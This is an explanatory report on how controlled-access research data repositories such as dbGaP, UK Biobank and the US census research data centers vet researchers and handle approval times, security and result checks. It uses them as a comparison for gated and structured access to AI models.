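# What controlled-access data repositories show about gated research access to AI models

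## What controlled-access repositories are and why they are compared with gated AI models

A controlled-access repository is a data archive that releases records about individual people or firms only to approved researchers and only for approved purposes. Governments and charities run these archives because some records are useful to science but risky to publish, such as a genome paired with a medical history, or a company's tax return. These archives are one form of gated access, which is any arrangement that requires researchers to get approval before using a resource.

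The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) distinguishes open, registered and controlled access, and uses "controlled" only for repositories that review each request in advance. In a draft policy of December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed that these repositories should, at a minimum, review requests before releasing data, check who is asking, restrict sharing with certain foreign countries and apply recognized security standards. A repository that only requires users to register for an account would not meet this standard.

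AI developers similarly choose between publishing a powerful model for anyone to download and letting people use it only under certain conditions. Controlled-access repositories are a useful comparison because gated AI models are new, while some data archives have vetted researchers for decades and have a record of delays, usage and publications.

### Three repositories

The Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) holds studies that relate people's genes (genotypes) to their traits and illnesses (phenotypes). The National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), part of NIH, built and runs it. In its launch notice, the National Library of Medicine (2007), NCBI's parent body, dated the first open summaries to December 2006 and the first requests for individual-level records to May 2007. By August 2016, dbGaP had released data on 1.09 million people from 671 studies, according to *Quickly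 identifying identical and closely related subjects in large databases using genotype*. NCBI later counted more than 2.8 million people and over 2,000 studies.

Anyone can read the study documents and summary statistics. Researchers who want the individual records apply to a data access committee, which decides whether a proposed use of controlled data is allowed. These committees consist of federal employees, according to an NIH (2026) filing on dbGaP's forms.

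Repositories control access to genomic data partly because a genome can identify a person even after names are removed. NCBI's *dbGaP Study Submission Guide* requires submitters to remove names, cities, telephone numbers and exact dates, and to replace each participant's identifier twice. But Mailman, Feolo and colleagues (2007), in *The NCBI dbGaP database of genotypes and phenotypes*, the paper that introduced the archive, warned that dense genomic data remain unique to one person after de-identification, and that someone with access to other databases could link them back to that person. Participants also consented to particular kinds of research, and the committees check each request against that consent. National security has since become another reason to control access. According to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, intelligence agencies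 warn that foreign states could use Americans' genomic data to identify and coerce individuals.

UK Biobank follows half a million volunteers who were aged 40 to 69 when assessed between 2006 and 2010. They answered questionnaires, had physical measurements taken, and gave blood, urine and saliva samples. Staff have since added genetic data, brain and body scans for part of the group, and links to hospital, cancer and death records. UK Biobank is a charity whose core funders are the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, and it opened to researchers in April 2012. This account comes from *The advantages of UK Biobank's open‐access strategy for health research* (Conroy, Sellors and colleagues, 2019), whose authors all worked for UK Biobank. To protect the volunteers, the charity withholds names and health service numbers, rounds home locations to the nearest kilometer, gives only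 the month and year of birth, and removes the face from certain brain images, but the remaining data still describe each person in great detail.

The phrase "open-access" in that title can mislead readers looking for evidence about openness, because UK Biobank controls access to its data. Nobody receives data without an approved application, and applicants must belong to an approved research institute and propose health research in the public interest. Within those limits, access is broad. UK Biobank treats academic and commercial applicants from any country alike, and Conroy and colleagues call its review of data requests relatively permissive.

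The census research data centers are much stricter. *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) describes their origin. The US Census Bureau holds survey answers from households and businesses, along with records from other agencies such as the tax service. A federal law, Title 13, forbids the Bureau to disclose information that identifies a person or a business. The Bureau tried publishing anonymized samples and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones), but neither fully replaces the originals. So in 1982 it founded the Center for Economic Studies, where qualified academics could analyze the originals on site, and it later opened secure rooms around the country with local universities as partners. Several other federal agencies now offer their data through the same network, the Federal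 Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs).

To work in one of these rooms, a researcher needs an approved project and Special Sworn Status, a clearance that involves a background check and an oath of confidentiality. Before any result leaves, Census officials conduct a disclosure review to check that it does not identify a person or firm. Firms need this protection at least as much as people do. A payroll table without names would still identify the one large factory in a small county.

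The three repositories also differ in whether researchers receive a copy of the data. Under dbGaP's founding rules, approved investigators downloaded encrypted files to their own secured computers. UK Biobank also sent out copies in its early years, but by 2019 it was exploring platforms that would let researchers work on the data where it was stored. At a census center, researchers use the data on site and cannot take copies away.

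### Open weights and structured access

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training sets. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Open weights are weights published for anyone to download. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* similarly describes open-sourcing as letting anyone download a copy.

Structured access means letting people use a model under conditions set by its holder, without giving them the weights. The idea in this form goes back to Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), which proposed "controlled, arm's length interactions" in place of open release. Under Shevlane's proposal, the developer must restrict what people can do with the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. The second task is the reason for withholding the weights, since users with their own copy could train the restrictions away.

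Structured access and gated access overlap but are not the same. A chatbot that anyone with an email address can use is structured access, since the company keeps the weights and sets the rules, but it isn't gated, because nobody has vetted the users. By NIH's standard it would count as registered access at most. A developer that sends its weights to a dozen vetted laboratories has gated the model but given up structured access to it. Among the repositories, the census centers come closest to a model that is both gated and structured, because the data stays with the holder, who inspects the results researchers take out. A dbGaP download is more like sending weights to a trusted laboratory under contract.

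The repositories might help to test the claim that a gate can keep most of the scientific benefit of openness while limiting harm. Shevlane's stated aim is similar, to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible while preserving access to those that people can use safely. The reasoning is that serious researchers will get through the gate and do most of the valuable work, so science loses little when everyone else is shut out, and most of those who would do damage are kept out too. Evidence of leaks and misuse bears on whether a gate limits harm. Testing whether it keeps most of the scientific benefit requires comparing the research done with the gate in place to the research that would have taken place without one.

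### Comparison with no access and comparison with open access

To judge what a gate does for science, we can compare it with no access, where outside researchers cannot use the resource or can do so only with great difficulty, or with open access, where anyone can use it. The same gate can do very well in the first comparison and badly in the second.

Suppose an archive of hospital records is open only to its own staff, who finish 3 research projects a year. The archive then begins to admit approved outsiders, and the total rises to 30 a year. If it had published the records instead, researchers would have finished 300. From these same figures, the archive's director can truthfully report that admitting outsiders increased research tenfold, and a critic can truthfully complain that restricting access prevented nine-tenths of the research the records could have supported.

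Gated access should be compared with what would otherwise happen. The Census Bureau is not allowed to publish its confidential records, so without its secure rooms researchers would have either no access or a public version with details removed or altered. An AI developer could release its model's weights openly, and the claim about gated models concerns how much of the benefit of open access they preserve. Evidence that the census centers are better than no access therefore supports only the weaker claim that gated access is better than none.

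Sensitive data has also been released openly. In March 2006, before dbGaP existed, an American repository for neurological research posted genome-wide data on Parkinson's disease patients and healthy controls. About a thousand researchers had used the data by the time of *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, a paper on gene discovery. That figure shows wide interest, but not how many of those researchers access controls would have kept out.

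Comparing controlled and open access by the number of users assumes that the resource would be the same either way. Volunteers' data may not meet that assumption, which favors controlled access. Half a million people might not have given their blood and medical records to a project that planned to publish the data online, so open access could have meant a smaller dataset. Publishing a model that a company has already trained does not reduce the resource in this way, although the prospect of having to publish might affect whether the company trains the next one.

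### Where a gate loses research

Totals like 3, 30 and 300 hide where the losses arise. Research output is roughly a product of four things:

output = potential users × uptake × share of projects finished × average value of a finished project

Potential users are the researchers who could benefit from the resource and whom the rules allow to apply. Uptake is the share of them who actually use it. If each user starts one project a year, the invented archive might look like this:

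| | No access | Gated access | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential users | 10 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Uptake | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Share of projects finished | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Average value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 3 | 30 | 300 |

In this example, the gate reduces output only by reducing the number of people who begin research. Its rules exclude 600 people, and the paperwork deters most of the rest. If the archive instead let 900 people apply and made applying easy enough that uptake returned to 40 percent, output would be 270, nine-tenths of the open figure, and the claim would hold. But small losses compound because the four terms are multiplied together. A gate that reduces each term by a fifth leaves only 41 percent of the open figure.

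Eligibility rules limit the number of potential users. Under NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, applicants must be permanent employees of their institution and hold a senior enough post. A doctoral student can work on the data only through a supervisor's application. NIH also bars institutions in countries it considers a security concern.

Fees, travel and the time it takes to write a proposal mainly affect how many researchers seek access, and even small burdens can deter them. An administrator told Nagaraj and colleagues that a one-hour commute to a census center is enough to stop a researcher from ever applying. UK Biobank charges lower fees for student projects and for groups from poorer countries, which makes sense only if fees deter people.

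Delay is harder to assign to a single term because it affects three of them. Some researchers never apply because they cannot wait for months. Others get approval, but their contract or funding ends before they finish. A late result may also be worth less, particularly if someone else has found it first. An interruption halfway through a project has similar effects. According to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025), new NIH security standards with 110 controls forced the institution to pause access to dbGaP, regardless of how far along projects were.

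Restrictions on use mostly affect how much value researchers get from the data. In its first years, UK Biobank required a well-defined research question and released only the data fields needed to answer it. This suited researchers who already knew what to look for but prevented exploratory work. UK Biobank later relaxed the rule, and by 2019 about a third of research groups were asking for the entire core dataset.

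### Why publication counts cannot settle the question

Repositories and their supporters often cite publication counts. Conroy and colleagues reported more than 600 publications from UK Biobank by 2019, and the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG, 2023) counted over 2,000 publications a year citing dbGaP. These counts show that gates do not stop research, but they don't measure how much research there would have been without the gate, or without the archive.

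Publication counts are hard to interpret as a measure of how well a repository shares data, because some data are more valuable than others. Researchers would write many papers using genetic data, scans and hospital records for half a million people under almost any access rules, so a high count for UK Biobank may reflect the data more than how the charity shares them. Increases over time are hard to interpret for a similar reason. dbGaP's holdings more than doubled after 2016, so publications could have increased even if applying for access had become harder.

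The other difficulty is that able researchers choose good data. Nagaraj and colleagues compared 589 economics papers that used confidential census records with about 91,000 that did not. Of the census papers, 14.6 percent appeared in one of the field's top five journals, nearly double the 7.65 percent of the others. But 59 percent of the census papers had an author who had already published in a top-five journal, against 38 percent of the rest, and such people tend to do well with any data. Among papers by the same author, the advantage fell to 50 percent.

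Comparing papers by the same author is much better than a raw count, but economists may save their best ideas for the data that are hardest to get. More importantly, the 50 percent figure measures what the records add to a paper, not what the gate adds or takes away. A gate that admits only the strongest projects will raise the average quality of the papers while reducing their number. In the invented archive, 30 finished projects worth 2 each have a total value of 60, compared with 300 from ordinary projects under open access.

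## How applications are reviewed and how long approval takes

Committee review is one of several steps between applying for controlled data and using them, and it is often not the slowest. Applicants may also need a signature from their university, a contract, ethics approval or a security clearance. Published approval times usually cover only some of these steps, so this section describes the steps before comparing times.

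### dbGaP

A professor might want to use several dbGaP studies to look for genes that affect both diabetes and kidney disease. Her university first registers her in NIH's online account system as a principal investigator, the scientist responsible for a project. She can then create a project and choose data.

She has to choose data by consent group, which is the set of participants in a study who agreed to the same uses of their data. One group might have allowed any health research, and another only research on diabetes. The groups do not overlap, so she needs approval for every group to study all the participants. If her interest in kidney disease rules out the diabetes-only group, she must narrow the project or work with fewer people.

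dbGaP limits the research statement to 2,000 characters. In that space she sets out her aims, study design and planned analysis, and explains why they fit the consent terms. She also writes a shorter summary for the general public, lists her collaborators, and names a senior IT official who can vouch for her university's security.

The request then goes to the university's signing official, who has the legal authority to commit the institution to NIH's terms. NIH's reviewers receive the request only after the official approves it. The official can also send it back for changes.

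A data access committee then reviews the request. Each dataset has its own committee, so a project that combines several datasets may need approval from more than one. According to NIH, committees check requests against its data-sharing policy, any rules of the particular program and the limits on how the data may be used. NIH does not list scientific merit among these criteria. Committees may ask for more information if the purpose is unclear or if the research could harm a group, for example by stigmatizing it.

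Some datasets also require approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants. The institution that submitted the data decides whether to require this approval, and applicants cannot substitute anything else for it. If the professor needs the approval and doesn't have it, she must go through a second review at her own institution before she can complete her request to NIH.

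NIH lists three common reasons for rejection: the ethics letter doesn't meet the dataset's requirements, the research statement conflicts with the consent limits, or the applicant made a mistake about personnel. Personnel mistakes include listing a collaborator from another institution, failing to name an IT director, and giving a personal email address for an official. Only the conflict with consent limits concerns what the researcher wants to do with the data, and the other two reasons are mostly paperwork problems.

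Researchers can correct and resubmit a request that was rejected or that the committee asked them to revise, but it goes back to the signing official before it rejoins the committee's queue. Changing one request means resubmitting the whole project, though datasets the committee has already approved remain available in the meantime. Approval lasts a year, after which the professor must renew it or close the project.

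*A mechanism for controlled access to GWAS data* (Ramos et al., 2013) describes one of the first of these committees, which handled data from six studies. The committee received 945 project requests through 2011 and approved 749, or 79 percent. The median time from receipt to approval fell from 14 days in 2007 to 8 days in 2011. These are good figures for a committee, but they cover only a small part of dbGaP in its early years and leave out everything that happened before the committee received a request.

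### UK Biobank

The same professor would have had a different experience at UK Biobank. The steps below applied until April 2026, when the charity suspended access to its research platform after a data breach. UK Biobank (2026) has since announced a full review of its access procedures, so some steps may change.

She would begin by registering as a researcher, separately from any project. UK Biobank staff check her identity, employer and publications to confirm that she is a genuine researcher. Its *Access Procedures* (2022) set a target of 5 days for these checks, and its later guidance allows 10 working days. Everyone else who will handle the data must register too.

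UK Biobank applicants explain in their application how the project relates to health and why it is in the public interest. *Completing your data access application form* advises them to name the condition they are studying and the types of data they will use, and to describe how the findings could improve health. Someone developing a statistical method has to explain how it would help health research. Applicants also declare conflicts of interest and say whether the results might be contentious.

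An administrative team checks that the application is complete, and a scientific team then assesses it. The scientific team can

- approve the application and list it for the charity's access committee, whose members may raise questions
- return it to the applicant for changes
- recommend that the committee refuse it
- refer it to the committee because it raises unusual, contentious, legal or ethical issues.

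In 2019, the access committee still discussed and approved every application. By 2022, staff could approve routine ones. The committee meets only four times a year, so staff approval helps most applicants, who might otherwise have to wait for the next meeting.

UK Biobank's reviewers do not try to judge whether a project is the best use of the data. UK Biobank says it will not second-guess the science unless a proposal is potentially untenable, absurd or unethical. It requires a project to have some boundaries: "An application to study anything about everything will not be successful." But it has not required a specific hypothesis since 2016–2017.

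UK Biobank gives refused applicants reasons and three months to ask for reconsideration. According to its guidance for applicants, these appeals go to the next quarterly committee meeting. If an appeal fails, the applicant normally cannot resubmit the same proposal for 12 months.

UK Biobank's review is simpler than dbGaP's in two ways. All its volunteers joined a single study with a common consent process, so applicants don't have to match their project to the different terms of many studies. UK Biobank also holds an ethics approval that covers most research uses, so researchers usually don't need their own. dbGaP cannot easily do the same, because it distributes studies that other institutions designed, each with its own consent forms.

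After approval, the professor has 90 days to pay a fee and complete the material transfer agreement to get the data. This contract sets the conditions for using the data, and its terms are the same for everyone and not negotiable. The professor, a person with authority to bind the university, and every collaborating institution must sign it, so a project with four institutions has to wait for the slowest one.

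Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Quick Guide* (2020), an introduction for drug developers, puts the whole process for a successful UK Biobank application at about 19 weeks as of April 2020. UK Biobank hoped to cut this to 12 weeks by the end of that year. Its later guidance gives an average of 15 weeks from submission to data release.

### The census research data centers

An economist who wants to study what happens to workers' wages after their employers merge starts by contacting the administrator of her nearest census center, well before she submits anything. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), she should expect to write a two- to three-page overview and then several drafts of the full proposal. The director must also agree to let her use the center. Unlike at dbGaP, a doctoral student can submit a proposal, with an adviser as co-investigator.

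The researcher submits the finished proposal through the Standard Application Process (SAP), the common application for confidential data held by US federal statistical agencies. At least two subject experts review it. Other staff check the policy issues, the risk of disclosing confidential information, and whether the data are available. She must show that public data could not answer her question and that her team can finish the work in the proposed time. The purpose must be statistical, which excludes commercial and regulatory uses.

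The Bureau will not approve some topics, however good the research design. Researchers cannot bring in data that reveal people's party affiliation, such as records of political donations, and the Bureau may turn down research on sensitive topics or populations. It also expects proposals not to make specific policy recommendations.

The most unusual requirement is that researchers must show that the main purpose of their project is likely to benefit the Census Bureau's programs in at least one of 13 ways. This is because Title 13, the law that keeps census records confidential, allows the Bureau to use temporary staff to help with its work, and outside researchers get access on that basis. Most proposals list new estimates about people or firms as one of the benefits, and empirical research tends to produce these anyway.

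Our economist has to do more, because most of the Bureau's data on firms include federal tax information. For those data she needs at least two benefits, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must also review the request. She might compare the Bureau's register of businesses with outside records of mergers and report how often the register misses a change of ownership, as earlier projects have done. In return for access, she would be checking the Bureau's data, which may not help her answer her own question. She must also write at least one technical report and one working paper for the Bureau.

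The U.S. Census Bureau takes at most 12 weeks to decide on an application after receiving it, according to its *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*. Reviews by other owners of the data can add time.

After approval, the economist applies for Special Sworn Status. She cannot apply earlier because she needs an approved project to show that she needs the clearance. She provides fingerprints, reports where she has lived, worked and traveled, and attends an interview. The Bureau advises researchers to allow at least 3 to 4 months before starting work, and longer if they are not US citizens. Applicants must also have lived in the United States for three of the previous five years, so a newly arrived economist would be ineligible.

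### What the published times measure

The figures for the three repositories start and stop at different points.

| Published time | Starts when | Stops when | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| dbGaP: 2 weeks | The signing official approves the request | The committee decides | Average |
| dbGaP: 2 to 6 months | A researcher sets up a new project | The researcher gets approval | Estimate |
| UK Biobank: 15 weeks | The researcher submits the application | UK Biobank releases the data | Average |
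| SAP, one agency: 53 days in 2025 | The agency's review begins | The agency's review ends | Average |
| Census Bureau: 12 weeks | The Bureau receives the application | The Bureau decides | Maximum |
| Special Sworn Status: 3 to 4 months | The clearance process begins | The researcher can start work | Minimum to plan for |

The two dbGaP figures differ so much because the two-week average covers only the committee's review, while the longer estimate covers the whole approval process. The two-week average is also old, since NCBI's *GaP FAQ Archive* (2009) gives the same figure in an entry from July 2017. The longer estimate comes from BioData Catalyst, an NIH platform on which researchers can analyze some dbGaP studies. Its *Understanding Access* says that getting approval often takes 2 to 6 months, depending on whether the data require local ethics approval, how quickly the researcher's institution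 reviews the application and how long the committee takes. Approval can then take another week or more to reach the platform. If both figures are right, the committee accounts for between a twelfth and a quarter of the wait.

Filling in the forms takes very little of the approval time. NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026), a filing on dbGaP's paperwork, estimates from simulations that an investigator needs 45 minutes to complete an initial request and a signing official needs 30 minutes to review it. The main burden on researchers is the wait for other people to act.

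When a committee returns a request, the researcher's total wait grows further beyond the committee's review time. Suppose the signing official takes two weeks to approve the diabetes project, and the committee takes two more before returning it because the ethics letter is inadequate. The professor needs six weeks to get a new letter. The official then takes another two weeks, and the committee approves the project two weeks after that. The professor has waited 14 weeks, but the committee can truthfully report an average of two weeks per review.

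The SAP has better statistics than most gates, but they too cover only part of the process. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which manages the SAP, publishes average review times in calendar days. NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives these figures:

| Type of application | Average in 2025 | Average since December 2022 | Time limit |
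|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 53 days | 75 days | 84 days |
| Several agencies | 129 days | 115 days | 168 days |
| Approval needed from outside the SAP | Not given | 196 days | None |

Single-agency reviews were faster in 2025 than over the whole period, while multi-agency reviews were slower. The faster reviews don't necessarily reflect better administration. Researchers submitted 317 applications in 2025, down from an average of about 440 a year in the previous two years, partly because some agencies had stopped accepting or reviewing them. The remaining agencies may always have been faster. The data also don't show how many applications missed the 84-day deadline. Some reviews could have taken much longer than that even though the average was 53 days, and NCSES acknowledges that the pauses pushed some over the limit.

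Another problem is that NCSES's figures exclude applications that researchers withdrew. The system also automatically withdraws applications after six months of inactivity. If 100 researchers apply, 70 are approved, 10 are refused and 20 give up after a request for changes, the approval rate is 70 percent with the withdrawals included and 87.5 percent without them. Excluding withdrawals could also make the average review time look too short, since researchers may be more likely to abandon slow applications.

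Approval rates also depend on how much filtering happens before submission. Census administrators discuss each idea with the researcher and help rewrite the proposal, so some unsuitable projects never reach the official reviewers. A high approval rate could then mean that administrators give good advice or that they discourage people early, and the review time would not show which.

### From submission to the first cleared result

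We can estimate how long a new researcher at the census centers spends waiting by combining the published times. The economist needs a decision on her proposal, then her clearance, and then a disclosure review before she can take any results out. The Census Bureau advises researchers to allow about 6 weeks for the disclosure review. The table counts 3 to 4 months as 91 to 122 days.

| Days of waiting | Census review at its maximum | Average SAP review, one agency, 2025 | Average SAP review, several agencies, 2025 |
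|---|---|---|---|
| Decision on the proposal | 84 | 53 | 129 |
| Special Sworn Status | 91–122 | 91–122 | 91–122 |
| Disclosure review | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Total | 217–248 | 186–217 | 262–293 |

The economist would wait about 7 to 8 months if the Bureau used its full 12 weeks, 6 to 7 months with an average single-agency review, and 9 to 10 months with several agencies involved. These totals are estimates rather than observed waits, and they combine averages with the Bureau's planning advice. The SAP averages cover all participating agencies, including some whose data researchers use elsewhere.

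They also leave out the time the research itself takes. If she needs six months to learn her way around the data and run her first analysis, her first cleared result arrives 12 to 16 months after she submits the proposal, not counting the time she spends drafting it with the administrator. But some of the waiting overlaps with other work. An economist with several projects can write up an old one while she waits to start a new one, and she can continue her analysis while the Bureau reviews her first results.

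In the single-agency case, the proposal review takes about a quarter of the total time, so halving it would save the economist less than four weeks. Letting her begin the background check when she submits the proposal could save nearly eight, because the check and the review would run at the same time. The drawback is that some people would undergo background checks for projects the Bureau later refuses.

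A seven-month wait is a nuisance for a typical project, which the Census Bureau says runs for 36 to 60 months, but it could rule out a project for a one-year fellowship or a master's thesis. It also rules out quick checks of someone else's result, since a researcher would have to wait months to do a few days' work.

### Ways to make approval faster

The SAP was created to make access easier. Previously, each of the 16 US statistical agencies and units had its own application process. A law passed in 2018 required a common one, and the online portal opened in December 2022. The portal now has a single application form and a catalog of 1,564 confidential data resources. Agencies use common review criteria and must decide within 12 weeks if the request involves one agency, or 24 if it involves several. Applicants can appeal a refusal, and agencies must publish statistics on their performance.

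A common form saves researchers from describing the same project differently for each agency, and the deadlines give them a date to plan around. But the published figures compare review times with the SAP's own limits, not with the times before December 2022, so they do not show how much time the reform saved. Each agency must still agree to the use of its own data, and an application to several agencies took more than twice as long in 2025 as an application to one.

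The deadlines also don't cover everything that happens after approval. The Statistics of Income Division, the part of the IRS that produces tax statistics, approved research projects in 2024 but could not bring the researchers on board because of a freeze on personnel work. At the end of 2025 those projects were still on hold, and the researchers could not use the data. Under a deadline that ran from submission to first use of the data, this delay would have counted as a failure.

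NIH's 2026 filing describes a new dbGaP application system that lets collaborators from different institutions join a single request. Previously, each institution had to submit its own request with the same title and research statement. Applicants can also search for their signing official and IT director instead of typing in their details, and renewing an unchanged project is simpler. These changes address some of the personnel errors that commonly lead to rejection, but NIH has not yet reported whether they shorten approval times.

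A more ambitious idea is to let software decide whether a proposal fits a dataset's consent terms. The Data Use Oversight System (DUOS), developed at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center in Massachusetts, does this by translating both into the same standard vocabulary. A dataset might carry codes meaning "diabetes research only" and "no commercial use." A university's proposal to study diabetes would match, but a drug company's proposal to study heart disease would not. A committee can use the result as advice or let it settle routine cases.

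*Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (Cabili et al., 2021) tested the system on data from the Broad Institute. The standard vocabulary could express 118 of 123 sets of consent limits (96 percent) and all 52 research proposals examined. The software's decisions agreed with the human committee's in every case.

This is encouraging evidence that many consent checks are routine enough to automate. But a test with 52 proposals from one institute could easily miss an error that occurs once in a hundred requests. The test also measured agreement with the committee, not time saved. How much time automation could save depends on how much of the wait the committee causes. In the invented 14-week example, instant committee decisions would reduce the professor's wait to 10 weeks, and she would still need her signing official twice and a new ethics letter.

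Reviewing people less often saves more time. *All of Us*, an NIH program that gathers health records, survey answers and genomic data from volunteers across the United States, approves researchers instead of individual projects. A university first signs an agreement covering its staff. A researcher then proves her identity, completes training and accepts a code of conduct. She can then start a project on the program's secure platform without waiting for a committee to approve it. She publishes a description of the project, and the program can review projects that raise concerns.

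Approving researchers rather than individual projects saves more applications as a researcher starts more projects. With five projects, she needs one approval instead of five. She can also test an uncertain idea without applying again. Her first access may still be slow if her university has not signed the agreement, and the average wait among registered researchers, even if short, would leave out people stuck at that stage.

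The older repositories already use parts of this approach. UK Biobank registers researchers separately from their projects. At the census centers, an economist who still has active Special Sworn Status can skip the 3 to 4 months of clearance for her next project. If the Bureau took its full 12 weeks to review the proposal, her total wait for a first cleared result would fall from 7 or 8 months to about 4. At dbGaP, a postdoctoral researcher doesn't need a new application if her supervisor already has approval. The supervisor can add her as an authorized downloader, and BioData Catalyst says the change reaches its platform in about 24 hours. The 2 to 6 months apply to researchers who can't be added this way.

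Approving the researcher works best when the same rules apply to every use of the data. *All of Us* designed its consent for broad research, so it does not need to compare each project with dozens of different consent forms. dbGaP could not simply adopt the same system, because even a trustworthy scientist may not use a diabetes-only dataset to study heart disease. It could, however, approve each researcher once, use software to check proposals against the consent terms, and send the committee only those the software cannot classify.

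## What approved researchers can do, and what it costs them

Approved researchers work on their own university's computers (dbGaP), on a cloud platform that the data holder controls (UK Biobank) or in a supervised room (the census centers). Tighter control makes the data harder to copy, but it slows ordinary tasks, such as showing a table to a co-author, and rules out some research.

| | dbGaP download | UK Biobank platform | Census center |
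|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data are | University's computers | Cloud servers | Census Bureau's servers |
| Where researchers work | At their own institution | Anywhere, over the internet | In a secure room, or remotely for some projects |
| Who checks results before they leave | Nobody outside the team | UK Biobank, under its 2026 plan | Census Bureau |

### Downloading data from dbGaP

Downloading gives researchers the most freedom. The professor looking for genes that affect both diabetes and kidney disease can install any software she likes on her university's system and run an analysis as often as she needs. No federal official inspects her tables before she shows them to a colleague. But NIH cannot see what happens to its data on her university's computers. It can punish misuse under its contract but cannot stop an approved user from copying a file.

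NIH therefore relies on the university to protect the data, and it has tightened its security requirements. Since January 25, 2025, researchers with new or renewed requests have had to keep dbGaP data on systems that comply with NIST SP 800-171, according to *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests*, a University of California San Diego form for its researchers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote this standard for sensitive government information held outside government. NIH applies it to derived data too, so the professor can't avoid it by moving a cleaned-up table of the data to her laptop.

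Besides encryption, the standard requires a university to limit which people and devices can reach the data, ask users for a second proof of identity at login, and log what they do. The university must also train staff, fix known software flaws, control physical access to the machines, prepare for breaches, and document how its system meets each requirement.

A professor can do very little of this herself. UCSD tells researchers that its signing office cannot approve a request until their IT environment complies, and that they may want to wait until then to do the paperwork. Renewals matter as much as new requests because dbGaP approval lasts only a year, so a project approved just before the rule took effect would have had to comply by early 2026 or stop.

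A large university can build one compliant system and share it among dozens of laboratories. A small college with two dbGaP users has to do much of the same work for two people. Renting space on a cloud platform that already complies may be easier for the college, and would give its researchers working conditions more like UK Biobank's.

### Generative models trained on controlled data

An AI model trained on controlled data can memorize parts of that data. Someone who obtained the weights might then be able to recover a participant's genetic information without applying to dbGaP.

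In 2025, NIH told researchers not to share generative models trained on controlled human genomic data outside the approved project or keep them after the project ends. In effect, NIH treats these models much like copies of the data.

Suppose the professor trains a model that generates artificial genomes for testing new software. She can publish a paper about it, but another laboratory can't download the model. That laboratory would need its own approval for the same data and would have to train the model again. When the professor's project closes, she has to delete the original. The rule protects participants even when nobody knows how much of their data a model has memorized, but it also prevents other scientists from building on a model that has memorized none of it.

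### UK Biobank's platform

From 2012, UK Biobank let researchers download data. It launched its Research Analysis Platform in 2021, and genome sequences have only ever been available there. In 2024 it moved the rest of its data to platform-only access. In The Transmitter's *Data access changes to UK Biobank stir unease in neuroscientists* (2024), chief executive Rory Collins said the charity had always planned to move everything once the platform could handle it.

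One reason for the move was the size of the data. *UK Biobank Pivoting to Platform-Only Model For Big Data Sharing* (Borfitz, 2024) reported that sequencing whole genomes on this scale produces petabytes of data, or millions of gigabytes. Few universities could store that much. UK Biobank also said it wanted more control over participants' health information than it could have over downloaded copies.

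When the charity announced the change, only about a third of active projects ran entirely on the platform. Teams that had already downloaded data could keep using their copies until their projects ended, but they could get updates only on the platform. A team studying who develops dementia, for example, would have to move to the platform to get the latest diagnoses.

DNAnexus' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the platform company's user guide, explains that a researcher creates a workspace for one approved application, and the platform fills it with the data fields that the application covers. This takes between 20 minutes and a day. She can share the workspace only with collaborators named on the application, and she can't copy files from it into a workspace for a different application. Each application also gets its own set of participant numbers, so two teams can't match their records by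 number.

The platform helps researchers who don't have large computers, since they can rent what they need and don't have to move huge files. A laboratory that already owns a powerful computing cluster gains much less. It has to pay for cloud computing while its own machines sit idle, and it may have to rebuild software it designed for them.

Projects that combine two protected datasets are the hardest. Suppose a hospital's rules forbid its brain scans from leaving its own secure system. A researcher can't bring the scans to UK Biobank's platform or take UK Biobank's records to the hospital. She could analyze each dataset separately and compare the results, but she couldn't train one model on all the individual records.

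UK Biobank accepted that some research might be difficult on the platform and offered download exemptions in exceptional cases. These never applied to genome sequences, according to its *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions*. By July 2026 the charity had stopped taking requests for new exemptions, as it announced in *Will we still be able to request an exemption to download data?*

Moving researchers onto a platform does not by itself keep the data there. DNAnexus warned users that its download restrictions were "not comprehensive" and that they had to obey their contract even when the software let them break it. In this respect the early platform was more like dbGaP than a census center.

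UK Biobank is adding a check on downloads after a data breach led it to close the platform in April 2026. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, all downloads will have to pass through an "airlock," and similar controls will apply to uploads from untrusted sources. The checking system is meant to catch individual records and anything else that could identify a participant. UK Biobank expected to spend about £2 million on it, according to the tender notice (UK Biobank, 2026).

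Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, set out a gradual return in which researchers will at first be able to run analyses but not download any results. Staff will then check results by hand, with limited capacity, and UK Biobank hopes to have an automated system by early 2027. A team can't put its results in a paper until they pass the check, even though UK Biobank's *Will the UKB-RAP be different?* promises very few differences in the analysis itself.

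Collins originally planned to start reopening in September 2026. On October 22 Collins wrote that an outside security firm had confirmed the platform met security requirements, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for government approval, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an event notice, describes a staged reopening and offers researchers a session on what they can take off the platform. To make up for the closure, UK Biobank has promised to extend every project by six months.

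### Working in a census center

The census centers have long had the kind of control that UK Biobank is now building. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) describes rooms with controlled doors, security cameras and a Census employee on site. Researchers use a terminal in the room, but the data stay on the Census Bureau's servers, so stealing the terminal would not give anyone the records.

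The U.S. Census Bureau forbids cell phones and internet use in the room. An economist who gets an error message can't search for it online or ask an AI chatbot to fix her code. If she forgot to bring a paper she needs, she has to leave the room to find it. Each interruption is small, but there may be many over a project lasting several years.

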